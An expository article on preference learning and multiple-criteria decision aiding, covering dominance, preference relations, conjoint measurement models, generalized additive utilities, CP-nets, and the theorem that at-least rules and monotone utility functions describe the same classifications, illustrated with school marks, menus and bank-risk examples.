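# Learning preference models as if-then rules, and what monotonicity and transitivity guarantee

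## Alternatives, criteria and if-then rules

A preference model describes mathematically how a person or group compares options. Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that builds such models from examples of people's decisions. Some of these models consist of if-then rules, such as "if a candidate has at least five years of experience and at least a good reference, then the candidate is at least acceptable". A reader can check such a model line by line, and under certain conditions it also has provable properties. In a monotone model, an option that matches or beats another in every respect never ranks below it. In a transitive model, if option A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

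### Alternatives and criteria

Alternatives are the options being judged, such as flats, loan applications, job candidates or two answers to the same question. The model represents each alternative as a list of values on attributes. A flat, for example, might be described by its rent, floor area and district. A criterion is an attribute whose values are ordered from worse to better. Floor area is a criterion for most tenants, but district becomes one only when somebody ranks the districts. For some criteria, such as rent, lower values are better.

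Słowiński, Greco and Matarazzo, in *Dominance-Based Rough Set Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Support*, use school marks to illustrate what makes an attribute a criterion. Pupils have marks in mathematics and physics, each of them bad, medium or good, and a mark for general achievement on the same scale. Mathematics is a criterion because its marks are ordered and because a better mark, with everything else unchanged, should not worsen the pupil's general achievement. The second condition is an assumption about the judge, and an analyst can get it wrong. Room temperatures have a numerical order, but 21 degrees is better than both 10 and 35, so an analyst who assumes that warmer is better builds a mistake into the model before any learning starts.

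Scales can also be ordinal or cardinal. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. Good is above medium and medium is above bad, but the two steps need not be equal. On a cardinal scale, such as rent in euros, the size of a difference also has meaning.

### Dominance

One alternative dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion. Suppose Ada has a good mark in mathematics and a medium one in physics, Ben has medium marks in both, and Cleo has a medium mark in mathematics and a good one in physics. Ada and Cleo both dominate Ben, but neither dominates the other, since each has the better mark in one subject. Under this definition, every alternative dominates itself, and two pupils with identical marks dominate each other. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) excludes these cases by requiring the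 dominating alternative to be strictly better on at least one criterion.

Dominance requires no knowledge of a person's tastes beyond the direction of each criterion, so it leaves many pairs of alternatives undecided. Two criteria with three levels each allow nine profiles of marks, which form 36 pairs, and dominance decides 27 of them, or three quarters. With five such criteria, it decides only about one quarter of the pairs. Deciding the rest requires more information about the person's tastes, which a preference model must include.

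### Preference, indifference and incomparability

One way to record a person's judgments in full is to ask, for every pair of alternatives a and b, whether a is at least as good as b and whether b is at least as good as a. Bouyssou and Vincke (2007), in *Binary relations and preference modelling*, build the standard vocabulary from these two answers. The relation "at least as good as" is called weak preference, often written a ≽ b, and the other preference relations are defined from it.

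| Is a at least as good as b? | Is b at least as good as a? | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for a | A teacher puts Ada (a) above Ben (b) |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for b | A teacher puts Cleo (b) above Ben (a) |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | A teacher holds Ada and Cleo equally good |
| No | No | Incomparability | A teacher cannot weigh Ada's mathematics against Cleo's physics |

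In its logical sense, "weak preference" means "at least as good as", and this is the sense that matters for transitivity. Some of the decision-aiding literature instead uses the term for a mild degree of strict preference, between indifference and strong preference.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, because in both cases the person has no favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If that person considered the two losses exactly equal, sparing one small pyramid would make the panda's extinction the worse loss. It probably would not, which suggests that the person finds the losses incomparable. Other gaps in a person's preferences can be resolved with a little reflection, and some never need to be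 resolved. For example, a person who knows which of five objects is best can choose it without ranking the other four.

A preorder is a transitive relation in which every alternative is at least as good as itself. In a complete preorder, every pair is comparable, so it ranks the alternatives from best to worst, possibly with ties. An example is a ranking with Ada and Cleo tied and Ben below them. A partial preorder may leave some pairs incomparable. Dominance is the standard example, as Szeląg, Greco and Słowiński note in *Variable Consistency Dominance-Based Rough Set Approach to Preference Learning in Multicriteria Ranking*. It puts Ada and Cleo above Ben but does not order Ada and Cleo.

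### Two kinds of examples and two kinds of model

People can give examples of their judgments by sorting alternatives into ordered classes, as a reviewer does when marking papers "reject", "weak reject", "weak accept" or "accept". They can also compare alternatives two at a time. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning*, describe how programs can collect comparisons without asking for them. When a search engine user clicks one result and skips its neighbours, the program records a preference for the clicked page. Operations researchers use "sorting" to mean assigning alternatives to ordered classes, which is close to what machine-learning researchers call ordinal classification.

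Assigning a paper to a class is an absolute judgment. A reviewer can reject every paper in a pile, whereas comparisons alone would only show which of the bad papers is the least bad. But comparisons can distinguish between two papers in the same class.

Models divide similarly into scoring models and pairwise models. A scoring model gives each alternative a score or class, from which comparisons follow. A pairwise model takes two alternatives and returns whether the first is at least as good as the second. The form of the data does not determine the form of the model. For example, an algorithm can turn the comparison "a over b" into the constraint that a's score must exceed b's, then search for scores that satisfy as many such constraints as possible. In the second part of their survey, Hüllermeier and Słowiński trace this technique to a neural network that Tesauro described in 1989.

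A scoring model always yields a complete preorder, because any two numbers are comparable and "greater than or equal to" is transitive. Conversely, if the set of alternatives is finite, every complete and transitive relation ≽ has a score g such that a ≽ b exactly when g(a) ≥ g(b). One such score sets g(a) to the number of alternatives that a is at least as good as, counting a itself. Bouyssou and Vincke state both directions as a single theorem.

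- Suppose a ≽ b. By transitivity, a is at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as, so g(a) ≥ g(b).
- Suppose a is not at least as good as b. Completeness then gives b ≽ a, so b's count includes everything in a's count. It also includes b, which a's count lacks, so g(b) > g(a).

For the teacher who ties Ada with Cleo, the scores are 3, 3 and 1. Only their order matters, so 30, 30 and 2 would work equally well.

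A pairwise model has no comparable guarantee. It computes its outputs for a against b, b against c and a against c separately, with no built-in link between them. A designer can prevent the model from preferring each of two alternatives to the other by using the difference h(a, b) − h(b, a), where h(a, b) is the strength of the evidence for a over b. This difference changes sign when the alternatives are swapped. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that transitivity is not as easy to ensure. If users still need a ranking, a common method is to add up each alternative's results against all the others and sort by the totals, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

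The looseness is sometimes an advantage, since people's judgments are not always transitive. Bouyssou and Vincke retell an example that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1956. There are 101 cups of coffee, numbered from 0 to 100, and each contains as many grains of sugar as its number. A drinker with a sweet tooth cannot taste the difference between any two neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but prefers cup 100 to cup 0. A pairwise model can reproduce these judgments exactly, which no score can do.

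### What a rule is

An if-then rule joins conditions on attributes to a conclusion. In a scoring model, the conditions are usually thresholds and the conclusion concerns a class. An at-least rule has lower bounds as its conditions, as in "if mathematics is at least medium and physics is at least good, then general achievement is at least good". An at-most rule has upper bounds, as in "if mathematics is at most bad, then general achievement is at most medium".

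Rules in a pairwise model have conditions on two alternatives at once. Szeląg and colleagues give an example for ranking students. If student a is strongly preferred to student b in mathematics, and a has at least 75 points out of 100 on a project while b has at most 80, then a is at least as good as b. Under this rule, a clear lead in mathematics can outweigh a deficit of up to five points on the project.

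A rule covers an alternative that meets all of its conditions, and the alternative supports the rule if it also fits the conclusion. Słowiński and colleagues illustrate this with 39 firms that the financial manager of a Greek industrial bank, ETEVA, had sorted by bankruptcy risk into "acceptable", "uncertain" and "non-acceptable". One of the induced rules uses only two of the twelve criteria: if a firm scores at least 3.5 on net income relative to net worth, and its managers' work experience is at least "high", then the firm is acceptable. The rule covers 20 firms, and all 20 support it because the manager had judged them acceptable. They are also the only acceptable firms in the sample, but this fit doesn't show how well the rule would classify new firms. Another firm has equally experienced managers but scores 1.9 on the income criterion, so the rule doesn't cover it and other rules have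 to classify it.

Each condition in these threshold rules concerns a single criterion, and the rule then combines the results, which is the two-stage pattern of a decomposable preference. Unlike in a weighted sum, a surplus on one criterion cannot make up for a shortfall on another within a single threshold rule. A firm with inexperienced managers fails the ETEVA rule however high its income is, and allowing a trade-off between income and management experience would require a second rule with different thresholds.

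### Why analysts ask for decisions and not for weights

The direct way to build a preference model is to ask the person for its parameters, which for a weighted sum are the weights. But few people have a considered opinion on the trade-offs that weights imply. Giving mathematics a weight of 2 and physics a weight of 1 commits the teacher to the view that one point in mathematics is worth two in physics, for the weakest and strongest pupils alike.

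A more basic problem is that sums of ordinal values have no fixed meaning. Suppose Dora has a good mark in mathematics and a bad one in physics, Ben has medium marks in both, and the subjects have equal weight. If bad, medium and good count as 1, 2 and 4, Dora leads by 5 to 4. If they count as 1, 3 and 4, Ben leads by 6 to 5. Both codings preserve the order of the marks. A rule with the threshold "at least medium" covers the same pupils under both codings.

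Analysts therefore often ask for example decisions and leave the parameters to an algorithm. Hüllermeier and Słowiński cite psychological work from the 1970s in which people were more confident making decisions than explaining them. They also mention that by 1967 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn could list twenty-four methods of estimating additive utilities, which they take as proof that direct questioning is hard. The list may show only that no method had become standard. More practically, examples can come from past behaviour, without an interview, and the person can check whether the finished model reproduces them.

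Confidence does not guarantee accuracy, though, and example decisions can contradict one another. A school committee may give one pupil a higher general mark than another who did better in mathematics and equally well in physics. Słowiński and colleagues advise against treating such cases as mere noise. The committee may have heard a tutor's opinion that is not in the data, or its members may have changed their minds during the meeting about how much mathematics should count.

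### The two fields behind the subject

Multiple-criteria decision aiding is a branch of operations research that has developed over about fifty years. Its early models were value functions, which score alternatives, and outranking relations, which compare them in pairs. In an outranking relation, criteria count for or against "a is at least as good as b" and can sometimes veto it. In 1982 Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published UTA, which fits a value function to a person's comparisons. In the late 1990s Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński adapted rough set theory, an existing theory of inconsistent data, to induce rules from decisions. Preference learning developed within machine learning, with search engines and recommender systems among its main applications. Its researchers typically have large, noisy data sets from many people, assume there is a pattern to discover, and measure success by accuracy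 on new cases. A decision analyst typically works with one person or a small group, using carefully chosen criteria and few examples, and regards preferences as something the person forms during the process. Hüllermeier and Słowiński call an experimental comparison of the two fields' end results meaningless because there is no common context or objective truth. That seems too strong in one respect, since anyone can measure how well a given model predicts choices that the same person makes later.

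Researchers who want AI systems to follow human preferences have reason to want preference models that are readable and coherent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used in training ChatGPT, a scoring model is fitted to people's judgments of outputs, and the system is then trained to produce outputs with high scores. If the model wrongly gives some outputs high scores, the system is trained to produce those too. Such errors are hard to spot in a neural network, but people could look for them in a short list of rules before that training begins. The classic argument for coherence is the money pump. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each exchange, can keep trading in a circle indefinitely and lose thirty cents each time around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only if the collector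 will always pay some amount for the next exchange, whatever exchanges came before. Even without that assumption, a system that has to pick one of the three stamps gets no guidance from such preferences.

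## Decomposable preference functions

Preferences are decomposable if a function can reproduce them by first evaluating each attribute separately and then combining the evaluations, as a threshold rule does. Several families of models have this two-stage structure but differ in how else they restrict a person's preferences. The strictest gives each attribute value a fixed number of points and adds them up, while the least strict can fit any set of answers.

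The models come from conjoint measurement, a theory that economists and psychologists began to develop in the early 1960s. In the formulas, x and y are alternatives with values x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ on n attributes, and ≽ again means "at least as good as".

### Models that score each alternative

The additive model is the oldest and best known:

x ≽ y exactly when u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) ≥ u₁(y₁) + … + uₙ(yₙ)

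The functions uᵢ turn values into points and can have any shape, so the model covers much more than weighted sums. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, describe a shopper who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No fixed weight per garment explains both choices, but diminishing returns can. If three pairs of trousers are worth 5 points, six pairs 6 and three jackets 4, the trousers win the first comparison by 5 to 4 and the mix wins the second by 9 to 6. Models that multiply positive evaluations are additive too, because logarithms turn products into sums without changing the order.

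Like any scoring model, the additive model makes preferences complete and transitive. It also makes them independent, which means that values two alternatives share don't affect how they compare. If two cars have equally good brakes, a buyer with independent preferences can compare them without knowing how good the brakes are. The additive model has this property because shared values add the same points to both sums.

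Independence lets an analyst measure one attribute against another. In *Modelling Preferences*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015) give the example of a student buying a sports car who would pay an extra €1,000, €17,500 instead of €16,500, to cut the acceleration time from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds. The student would also pay an extra €1,000 to get from 29.2 to 28.9 seconds, so both improvements are worth the same number of points, regardless of the cars' brakes and roadholding. For slower cars, the student would need an improvement of a full second, from 31 to 30, to pay the extra €1,000.

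The model is hard to test, however. For finite sets of alternatives, the conditions that guarantee an additive representation form an infinite list, which Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement*, consider hardly interpretable. In 1971 Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published a simpler alternative, the transitive decomposable model, which replaces the sum with an unspecified function F that increases in every argument:

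x ≽ y exactly when F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)) ≥ F(u₁(y₁), …, uₙ(yₙ))

Each alternative still has one score, so the preference is still complete and transitive. Independence now holds only for one attribute at a time, a property called weak independence. Suppose a freelancer ranks contracts by total pay, which is the weekly fee plus a weekly allowance, times the number of weeks. Contract A offers a fee of €900 a week for two weeks, and contract B offers €500 a week for three weeks. If both include an allowance of €100, A pays €2,000 and B pays €1,800. If both include €500, A pays €2,800 and B pays €3,000. Changing the shared allowance reverses the ranking, so the preference is not independent. But when two contracts differ in only one attribute, the freelancer always prefers the one with the higher fee, higher allowance or longer term.

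Bouyssou and Pirlot (2004), in *Preferences for multi-attributed alternatives*, show how the restrictions on F correspond to properties of the preference when the set of alternatives is finite or countably infinite:

- If F can be any function, the model fits every complete and transitive preference.
- If F must never decrease when one of its arguments rises, the model fits those that also have the cancellation property: the order of values on one attribute never reverses when the other attributes change. The paper's name for this is weak separability.
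- If F must strictly increase, the model fits those that are also weakly independent, which is the result of Krantz and colleagues.

The difference between the last two matters for rules. Suppose a school grades pupils by their worst mark. Raising a mathematics mark from bad to good improves the grade if the pupil is good at physics, but not if the pupil is bad at physics. A better mathematics mark may leave the grade unchanged but never lowers it, so the grades have the cancellation property without being weakly independent. Threshold rules, such as the bank's rule for acceptable firms, behave the same way.

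### Models that weigh differences

A second group of models compares the two alternatives on each attribute first, and then combines the differences. Amos Tversky proposed the additive difference model in 1969:

x ≽ y exactly when Φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + Φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) ≥ 0

Each function Φᵢ determines how much a difference on attribute i counts. It is increasing and odd, so a disadvantage counts as much against x as an equal advantage counts for it. The preference is complete because swapping x and y reverses the sign of the total, and independent because shared values give a difference of zero, but it need not be transitive.

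Suppose a tenant gives one point for every extra 10 square metres of floor area, but cubes the difference in rent, measured in hundreds of euros, so that €100 counts for one point and €200 for eight. Flat A has 40 square metres and costs €800, flat B has 60 and costs €900, and flat C has 80 and costs €1,000. B beats A by 2 points to 1, and C beats B by the same margin. But when the tenant compares A with C, C gets 4 points for its extra space and A gets 8 for its lower rent, so A beats C and the preferences form a cycle.

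This tenant's preferences are transitive on each attribute alone, because more space is always better and so is lower rent. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2004), in *‘Additive difference’ models without additivity and subtractivity*, count this transitivity as an advantage of Tversky's model, since they expect intransitivity mainly when people combine several attributes. The coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar is an exception, because their intransitive indifference involves only sugar. Tversky's model cannot represent this indifference, since a strictly increasing Φᵢ turns every difference in uᵢ, however small, into a preference.

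The nontransitive additive model can. It replaces the subtraction with any function pᵢ of the two values:

x ≽ y exactly when p₁(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙ(xₙ, yₙ) ≥ 0

For the coffee drinker, p is 0 for identical or neighbouring cups, 1 when the first cup is sweeter by at least two grains, and −1 when the second is. Without restrictions on pᵢ, the model doesn't guarantee reflexivity, meaning that every alternative is at least as good as itself. Setting pᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 0 guarantees both reflexivity and independence. Completeness follows if the functions are also skew-symmetric, meaning that pᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = −pᵢ(yᵢ, xᵢ).

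The most general member of the family, which Goldstein introduced in 1991, drops the addition as well. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it model M:

x ≽ y exactly when F(p₁(x₁, y₁), …, pₙ(xₙ, yₙ)) ≥ 0

| Model | First stage | Second stage | Complete? | Transitive? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Scores each value | Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitive decomposable | Scores each value | Increasing F | Yes | Yes | For single attributes |
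| Additive difference | Subtracts scores and rescales the result | Sum | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Nontransitive additive | Any function of the two values | Sum | If pᵢ is skew-symmetric | Not always | If pᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 0 |
| Nontransitive decomposable (M) | Any function of the two values | Any F | Not always | Not always | Not always |

### Why the unrestricted model says nothing

On a finite or countably infinite set of alternatives, model M fits every possible relation. We can give each ordered pair of values on each attribute its own number, so that p₁(x₁, y₁), …, pₙ(xₙ, yₙ) together identify the pair of alternatives x and y. We can then define F to be 1 when the person considers x at least as good as y, and −1 otherwise. This makes F a lookup table of the person's answers, which could be built even if the answers were random. An analyst therefore learns nothing about the preferences in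 a data set from finding that it fits model M.

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Following the traces*, call such representations trivial and use them only as a starting point for adding restrictions, but some restrictions have no effect. For example, one could require the first-stage function pᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) to respect an order of the values on attribute i, rising when x improves on that attribute and falling when y does. The paper on additive difference models proves that this requirement excludes nothing as long as F remains free, since F can undo any order the first stage imposes. Decomposability becomes restrictive when F must respect the first-stage differences, or when the restrictions tie pᵢ and F together, as in the first variant below.

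### What each restriction buys

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) add restrictions to model M one at a time and identify exactly which preferences still fit. A prime after a model's name means that F strictly increases in every argument. Without the prime, F only has to be nondecreasing. The results in the table hold for finite and countably infinite sets. The text below explains the conditions RC1, RC2 and TC.

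| Model | Restriction added | Preferences that fit |
|---|---|---|
| M | None | All |
| M0 | pᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 0 and F(0, …, 0) ≥ 0 | Reflexive and independent |
| M1 and M1′ | M0 with monotone F | Reflexive, independent, RC1 |
| M2 and M2′ | M1 or M1′ with skew-symmetric pᵢ | Reflexive, RC1, RC2 |
| M3 | M2 with odd F | Complete, RC1, RC2 |
| M3′ | M2′ with odd F | Complete, TC |

**M0.** Independence alone still allows absurd preferences. Let pᵢ be the difference xᵢ − yᵢ on each of two attributes, and let F be their product. This fits M0, but x counts as at least as good as y even when it is worse on both attributes, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

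**M1.** A monotone F rules this out. The corresponding condition, RC1, concerns two differences on the same attribute, xᵢ over yᵢ and zᵢ over wᵢ. The letters a, b, c and d stand for combinations of values on all the other attributes:

If (xᵢ, a) ≽ (yᵢ, b) and (zᵢ, c) ≽ (wᵢ, d), then (xᵢ, c) ≽ (yᵢ, d) or (zᵢ, a) ≽ (wᵢ, b).

Each difference is favourable enough in its own context, so the more favourable of the two is also enough in the other context. In M1, this holds because if pᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) is at least as large as pᵢ(zᵢ, wᵢ), substituting it for pᵢ(zᵢ, wᵢ) in the second comparison cannot lower F, so F stays at or above zero. If it is smaller, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. Conversely, RC1 makes it possible to rank all differences on an attribute from least to most favourable, and the values of pᵢ can follow that ranking.

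The freelancer's preference violates RC1. Contract A is better with equal allowances of €100, and contract B is better with equal allowances of €500. RC1 would require B to be at least as good with €100, or A to be at least as good with €500, but neither is true. So a preference can fit the transitive decomposable model without fitting M1, and the models do not form a single chain from strict to general. Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest obtaining the transitive model directly from M by adding completeness, transitivity and weak independence.

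Requiring F to be strictly increasing rules out no preferences at this stage, so M1 and M1′ share a row. Only the sign of F affects the preference, so its value can increase with the differences. For example, F can be exp(p₁ + … + pₙ) when x ≽ y and −exp(−p₁ − … − pₙ) otherwise.

**M2.** In M1, an advantage and the corresponding disadvantage need not be related. In one of the paper's examples, having 3 instead of 1 on an attribute counts for 2 points and having 11 instead of 10 counts for 1, but the reverse differences count for −2 and −10. RC2 excludes such cases by requiring that if zᵢ over wᵢ is more favourable than xᵢ over yᵢ, then wᵢ over zᵢ is at least as unfavourable as yᵢ over xᵢ. In M2, if one alternative is strictly better than another on every attribute where they differ, it is also strictly better overall. M1 guarantees only that the other alternative is not at least as good.

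M2 still allows incomparability. Suppose F(p₁, p₂) = p₁ + p₂ + p₁p₂, and x leads y by 1/4 on one attribute and trails y by 1/4 on the other. F is −1/16 whether we compare x with y or y with x, so neither is at least as good as the other.

**M3 and M3′.** If F is odd, swapping x and y changes its sign, which makes the preference complete. F must also be exactly zero for ties, so it now matters whether F is nondecreasing (M3) or increasing (M3′). In M3, F can be flat at zero. Suppose a person notices a difference only if it totals at least 1 point across two attributes. If one alternative trails another by 0.6 points on each attribute, the person is indifferent between them on either attribute alone but strictly prefers the other overall, because the total deficit is 1.2 points. Bouyssou and Pirlot see no reason to forbid this, since differences too small to notice separately may well be noticeable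 together.

M3′ does forbid it. An alternative that is at least as good on every attribute is at least as good overall, and a strict advantage on one attribute makes it strictly better. The condition for M3′ is triple cancellation, TC:

If (xᵢ, a) ≽ (yᵢ, b), (zᵢ, b) ≽ (wᵢ, a) and (wᵢ, c) ≽ (zᵢ, d), then (xᵢ, c) ≽ (yᵢ, d).

In the first comparison, having xᵢ instead of yᵢ is enough to make up for having a instead of b on the other attributes. In the second, having wᵢ instead of zᵢ is at most just enough to do so. The advantage of xᵢ over yᵢ is therefore at least as large as that of wᵢ over zᵢ, so it must be enough wherever the second advantage is, including with c against d on the other attributes.

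M3′ is close to monotonicity, but its relation "at least as good on one attribute" need not be transitive. The values of a criterion, by contrast, have a fixed order. For criteria, Bouyssou and Pirlot define compatibility with dominance in their paper on multi-attributed alternatives. If x ≽ y, then any alternative that dominates x must be at least as good as any alternative that y dominates. On a finite or countable set, a reflexive preference is compatible with dominance for some ordering of the values exactly when it can be represented by a function of the evaluations uᵢ(xᵢ) and uᵢ(yᵢ) that is increasing in the evaluations of x and decreasing in those of y. If the preference is complete and transitive, the cancellation property is enough. Without transitivity, compatible preferences can contain cycles, for example when a simple majority of criteria decides each comparison.

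### When the wine depends on the dish

To test independence for one attribute, an analyst holds everything else fixed, asks which value is better, and then repeats the question with different values on the other attributes. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, provide a ranking that fails this test. A menu consists of beef or fish, red or white wine, and lemon or mustard, which gives eight combinations:

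1. Beef, red wine, mustard
2. Beef, white wine, mustard, tied with fish, white wine, lemon
3. Beef, red wine, lemon
4. Fish, white wine, mustard, tied with fish, red wine, lemon
5. Beef, white wine, lemon
6. Fish, red wine, mustard

Red wine is better than white with beef and mustard, but white is better than red with fish and mustard. An additive model would have to give red wine both more and fewer points than white. Any other monotone F also fails, because reversing the order of the wines violates the cancellation property. M0 and all its variants fail too, since they require independence. The ranking is still complete and transitive, and numbering the places gives it a score, but no score can rate the wine separately and always increase with that rating.

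One remedy is to treat interacting attributes as a single attribute, such as "dish with wine". That isn't enough here, because mustard is still better than lemon with beef but worse with fish. Merging all three attributes would restore independence, but only trivially, because there would be nothing left to decompose.

Generalized additive utilities avoid this by adding up points for small groups of attributes that may overlap. For the menus, one table covers dish and wine and another covers dish and condiment:

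| | Red | White | Lemon | Mustard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Fish | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Beef with red wine and mustard scores 5 + 7 = 12, fish with red wine and mustard scores 1 + 2 = 3, and the other totals reproduce the ranking, including its ties. The size of the attribute groups determines how much there is to learn. Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 alternatives, but tables for all single attributes and pairs have only 200 entries. Bigot and colleagues show that each comparison a person makes becomes a linear inequality in these entries, so a linear program can find tables that fit the comparisons.

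CP-nets (conditional preference networks) use no numbers. For each attribute, a person names the other attributes that affect how they rank its values. They then rank those values for each combination of the named attributes' values, all else being equal. In an example from *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004), a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These three statements happen to order all four dinners, from fish soup with white wine down to vegetable soup with white wine. If the diner preferred white wine with either soup, the statements would not order fish soup with red wine relative to vegetable soup with white wine. Such statements contain no trade-offs between attributes. The usual algorithms also work best when the dependencies contain no loop. The eight-menu ranking has one, because the better wine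 depends on the dish and the better dish depends on the wine.

Lexicographic preference trees rank alternatives by the most important attribute and use the next one only to break ties. Both the next attribute and the order of values can depend on the branch. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, describe a traveller who would rather leave now than wait, whatever the destination. If the holiday has to wait, the means of transport comes next, with the car ahead of the plane, and then the city. Such a tree always gives a complete ranking without ties, but no advantage lower in the tree can make up for a loss higher up. This rigidity reduces the number of examples needed to learn a tree, which Fargier and colleagues prove grows at most logarithmically with the number of attributes.

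| Structure | How wine can depend on the dish | Resulting preference | Fits the eight-menu ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized additive utility | Points for each dish-and-wine pair | Complete and transitive, ties allowed | Yes |
| CP-net without loops | A separate order of wines for each dish | Transitive, often incomplete | No, the dependencies form a loop |
| Lexicographic preference tree | A different order of wines on each branch | Complete and transitive, no ties | No, the ranking has ties |

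## When a set of rules is equivalent to a preference function

At-least rules and monotone scores can describe exactly the same ways of sorting alternatives into ordered classes. *Axiomatization of utility, outranking and decision rule preference models* (Słowiński, Greco and Matarazzo, 2002) states this as a theorem. A person's classification can be described either way when it has the cancellation property, which an analyst can check from the person's verdicts alone, before choosing any scores, weights or rules.

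The theorem concerns complete classifications, in which the person has assigned every possible combination of attribute values to a class. The classes run from 1 (worst) to m (best), and none is empty.

### The cancellation property for classes

For classes, the cancellation property concerns two alternatives, (xᵢ, a) and (yᵢ, b), where xᵢ and yᵢ are values on attribute i, and a and b are combinations of values on all the other attributes:

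If (xᵢ, a) is in class r and (yᵢ, b) is in class s, then (yᵢ, a) is in class r or higher, or (xᵢ, b) is in class s or higher.

With C(x) for the class of x, the condition is shorter:

C(yᵢ, a) ≥ C(xᵢ, a) or C(xᵢ, b) ≥ C(yᵢ, b)

If two alternatives exchange their values on one attribute, at most one may drop to a lower class. If both dropped, xᵢ would be better than yᵢ when combined with a but worse when combined with b.

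Suppose a diner accepts beef with red wine and fish with white wine, but rejects the other two pairings. Swapping the wines in the two accepted menus makes both unacceptable, so no set of at-least rules can describe this diner. Other rules can, such as "if the dish is beef and the wine is red, then the menu is acceptable". Bouyssou and Marchant (2005) point out in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I* that rules with unrestricted conditions place practically no limits on a classification, so the theorem is nontrivial only because at-least rules must use thresholds.

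The cancellation property doesn't presuppose which values are better. A person sorting hotel rooms can prefer a moderate temperature, as long as they rank temperatures in the same order at every price and noise level. If the analyst has fixed the order of values in advance, it is enough to check that no alternative is in a lower class than one it dominates. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, prove that any classification that passes this check has the cancellation property.

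In a 1991 study of how people categorize things, the psychologist William Goldstein proposed the condition and called it context-independence. He proved that it is equivalent to a monotone score for two and three classes. Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński later rediscovered the result, extended it to any number of classes and added the equivalence to a set of rules.

### Four equivalent descriptions

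According to the theorem, a classification that fits any one of these descriptions fits all four:

1. **Cancellation property.** The classification satisfies the condition above on every attribute.
2. **Utility function with thresholds.** Each value xᵢ has a numerical evaluation gᵢ(xᵢ). A function f combines the evaluations and never decreases when one of them rises. There are thresholds z₂ < … < zₘ such that x is in class t or higher exactly when f(g₁(x₁), …, gₙ(xₙ)) ≥ zₜ.
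3. **Outranking function with reference profiles.** Each class t from 2 upwards has a reference profile pᵗ, a list of values that serves as its lower limit. A function s compares x with the profile. It never decreases when x improves and never increases when the profile does, and x is in class t or higher exactly when s ≥ 0.
4. **At-least rules.** Every alternative in a class t from 2 upwards meets the conditions of some rule that concludes "at least class t", and of no rule with a higher conclusion. Alternatives that match no rule are in class 1.

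Słowiński, Greco and Matarazzo left out the proofs to save space. Bouyssou and Marchant supplied short proofs in a two-part study. The first part covers two classes, and the second, *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, II* (2005), covers any number of classes.

The first step in the proofs is to order the values on each attribute. A value xᵢ is at least as good as yᵢ if replacing yᵢ with xᵢ never lowers the class, whatever the other values are. If neither value were at least as good as the other, replacing either one with the other would lower the class for some combination of the other values, which the cancellation property forbids. The values on each attribute therefore form a ranking, possibly with ties, and gᵢ(xᵢ) can be the position of xᵢ in that ranking, counted from the bottom.

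With this ranking, each alternative x in class 2 or higher gives the rule "if an alternative is at least as good as x on every attribute, then it is in at least the class of x". Every x matches its own rule. No rule places an alternative too high, because if y matches the rule for x, we can turn x into y one attribute at a time. Each step replaces a value with one that is at least as good, so the class never falls, and y ends up in the class of x or higher.

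For the utility function, f can return the class number, with thresholds 2, 3, …, m. The same one-attribute-at-a-time argument shows that f never decreases and that two alternatives with equal evaluations are in the same class. For the outranking function, let the profile pᵗ be any alternative in class t, and let s be the class number of x minus t.

The remaining step is to show that the rules imply the cancellation property. Suppose (xᵢ, a) matches a rule for class r and (yᵢ, b) matches a rule for class s. The better of xᵢ and yᵢ meets both rules' thresholds on attribute i. If it is yᵢ, then (yᵢ, a) still matches the rule for class r. If it is xᵢ, then (xᵢ, b) still matches the rule for class s. Either way, one of the two alternatives keeps its class, as the property requires. If r or s is 1, there is nothing to prove, because no class is lower. The arguments for the functions f and s are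 the same, with "the function does not fall" in place of "still matches the rule".

Requiring the function to be strictly increasing rules out some preferences but no classifications, because two alternatives in the same class can have different scores as long as both lie between the same thresholds.

The theorem also holds with upper limits in place of lower ones, so at-most rules can also describe any classification with the cancellation property.

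### The school director's nine verdicts

Słowiński and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a school director who judges students by their marks in mathematics and literature. Each mark is bad, medium or good, and the director's overall verdict is bad or good. The table shows the verdict for each of the nine possible profiles, with a utility in brackets.

| Mathematics | Literature: bad | Literature: medium | Literature: good |
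|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad (0) | Bad (1) | Bad (2) |
| Medium | Bad (1) | Good (4) | Good (5) |
| Good | Good (4) | Good (6) | Good (8) |

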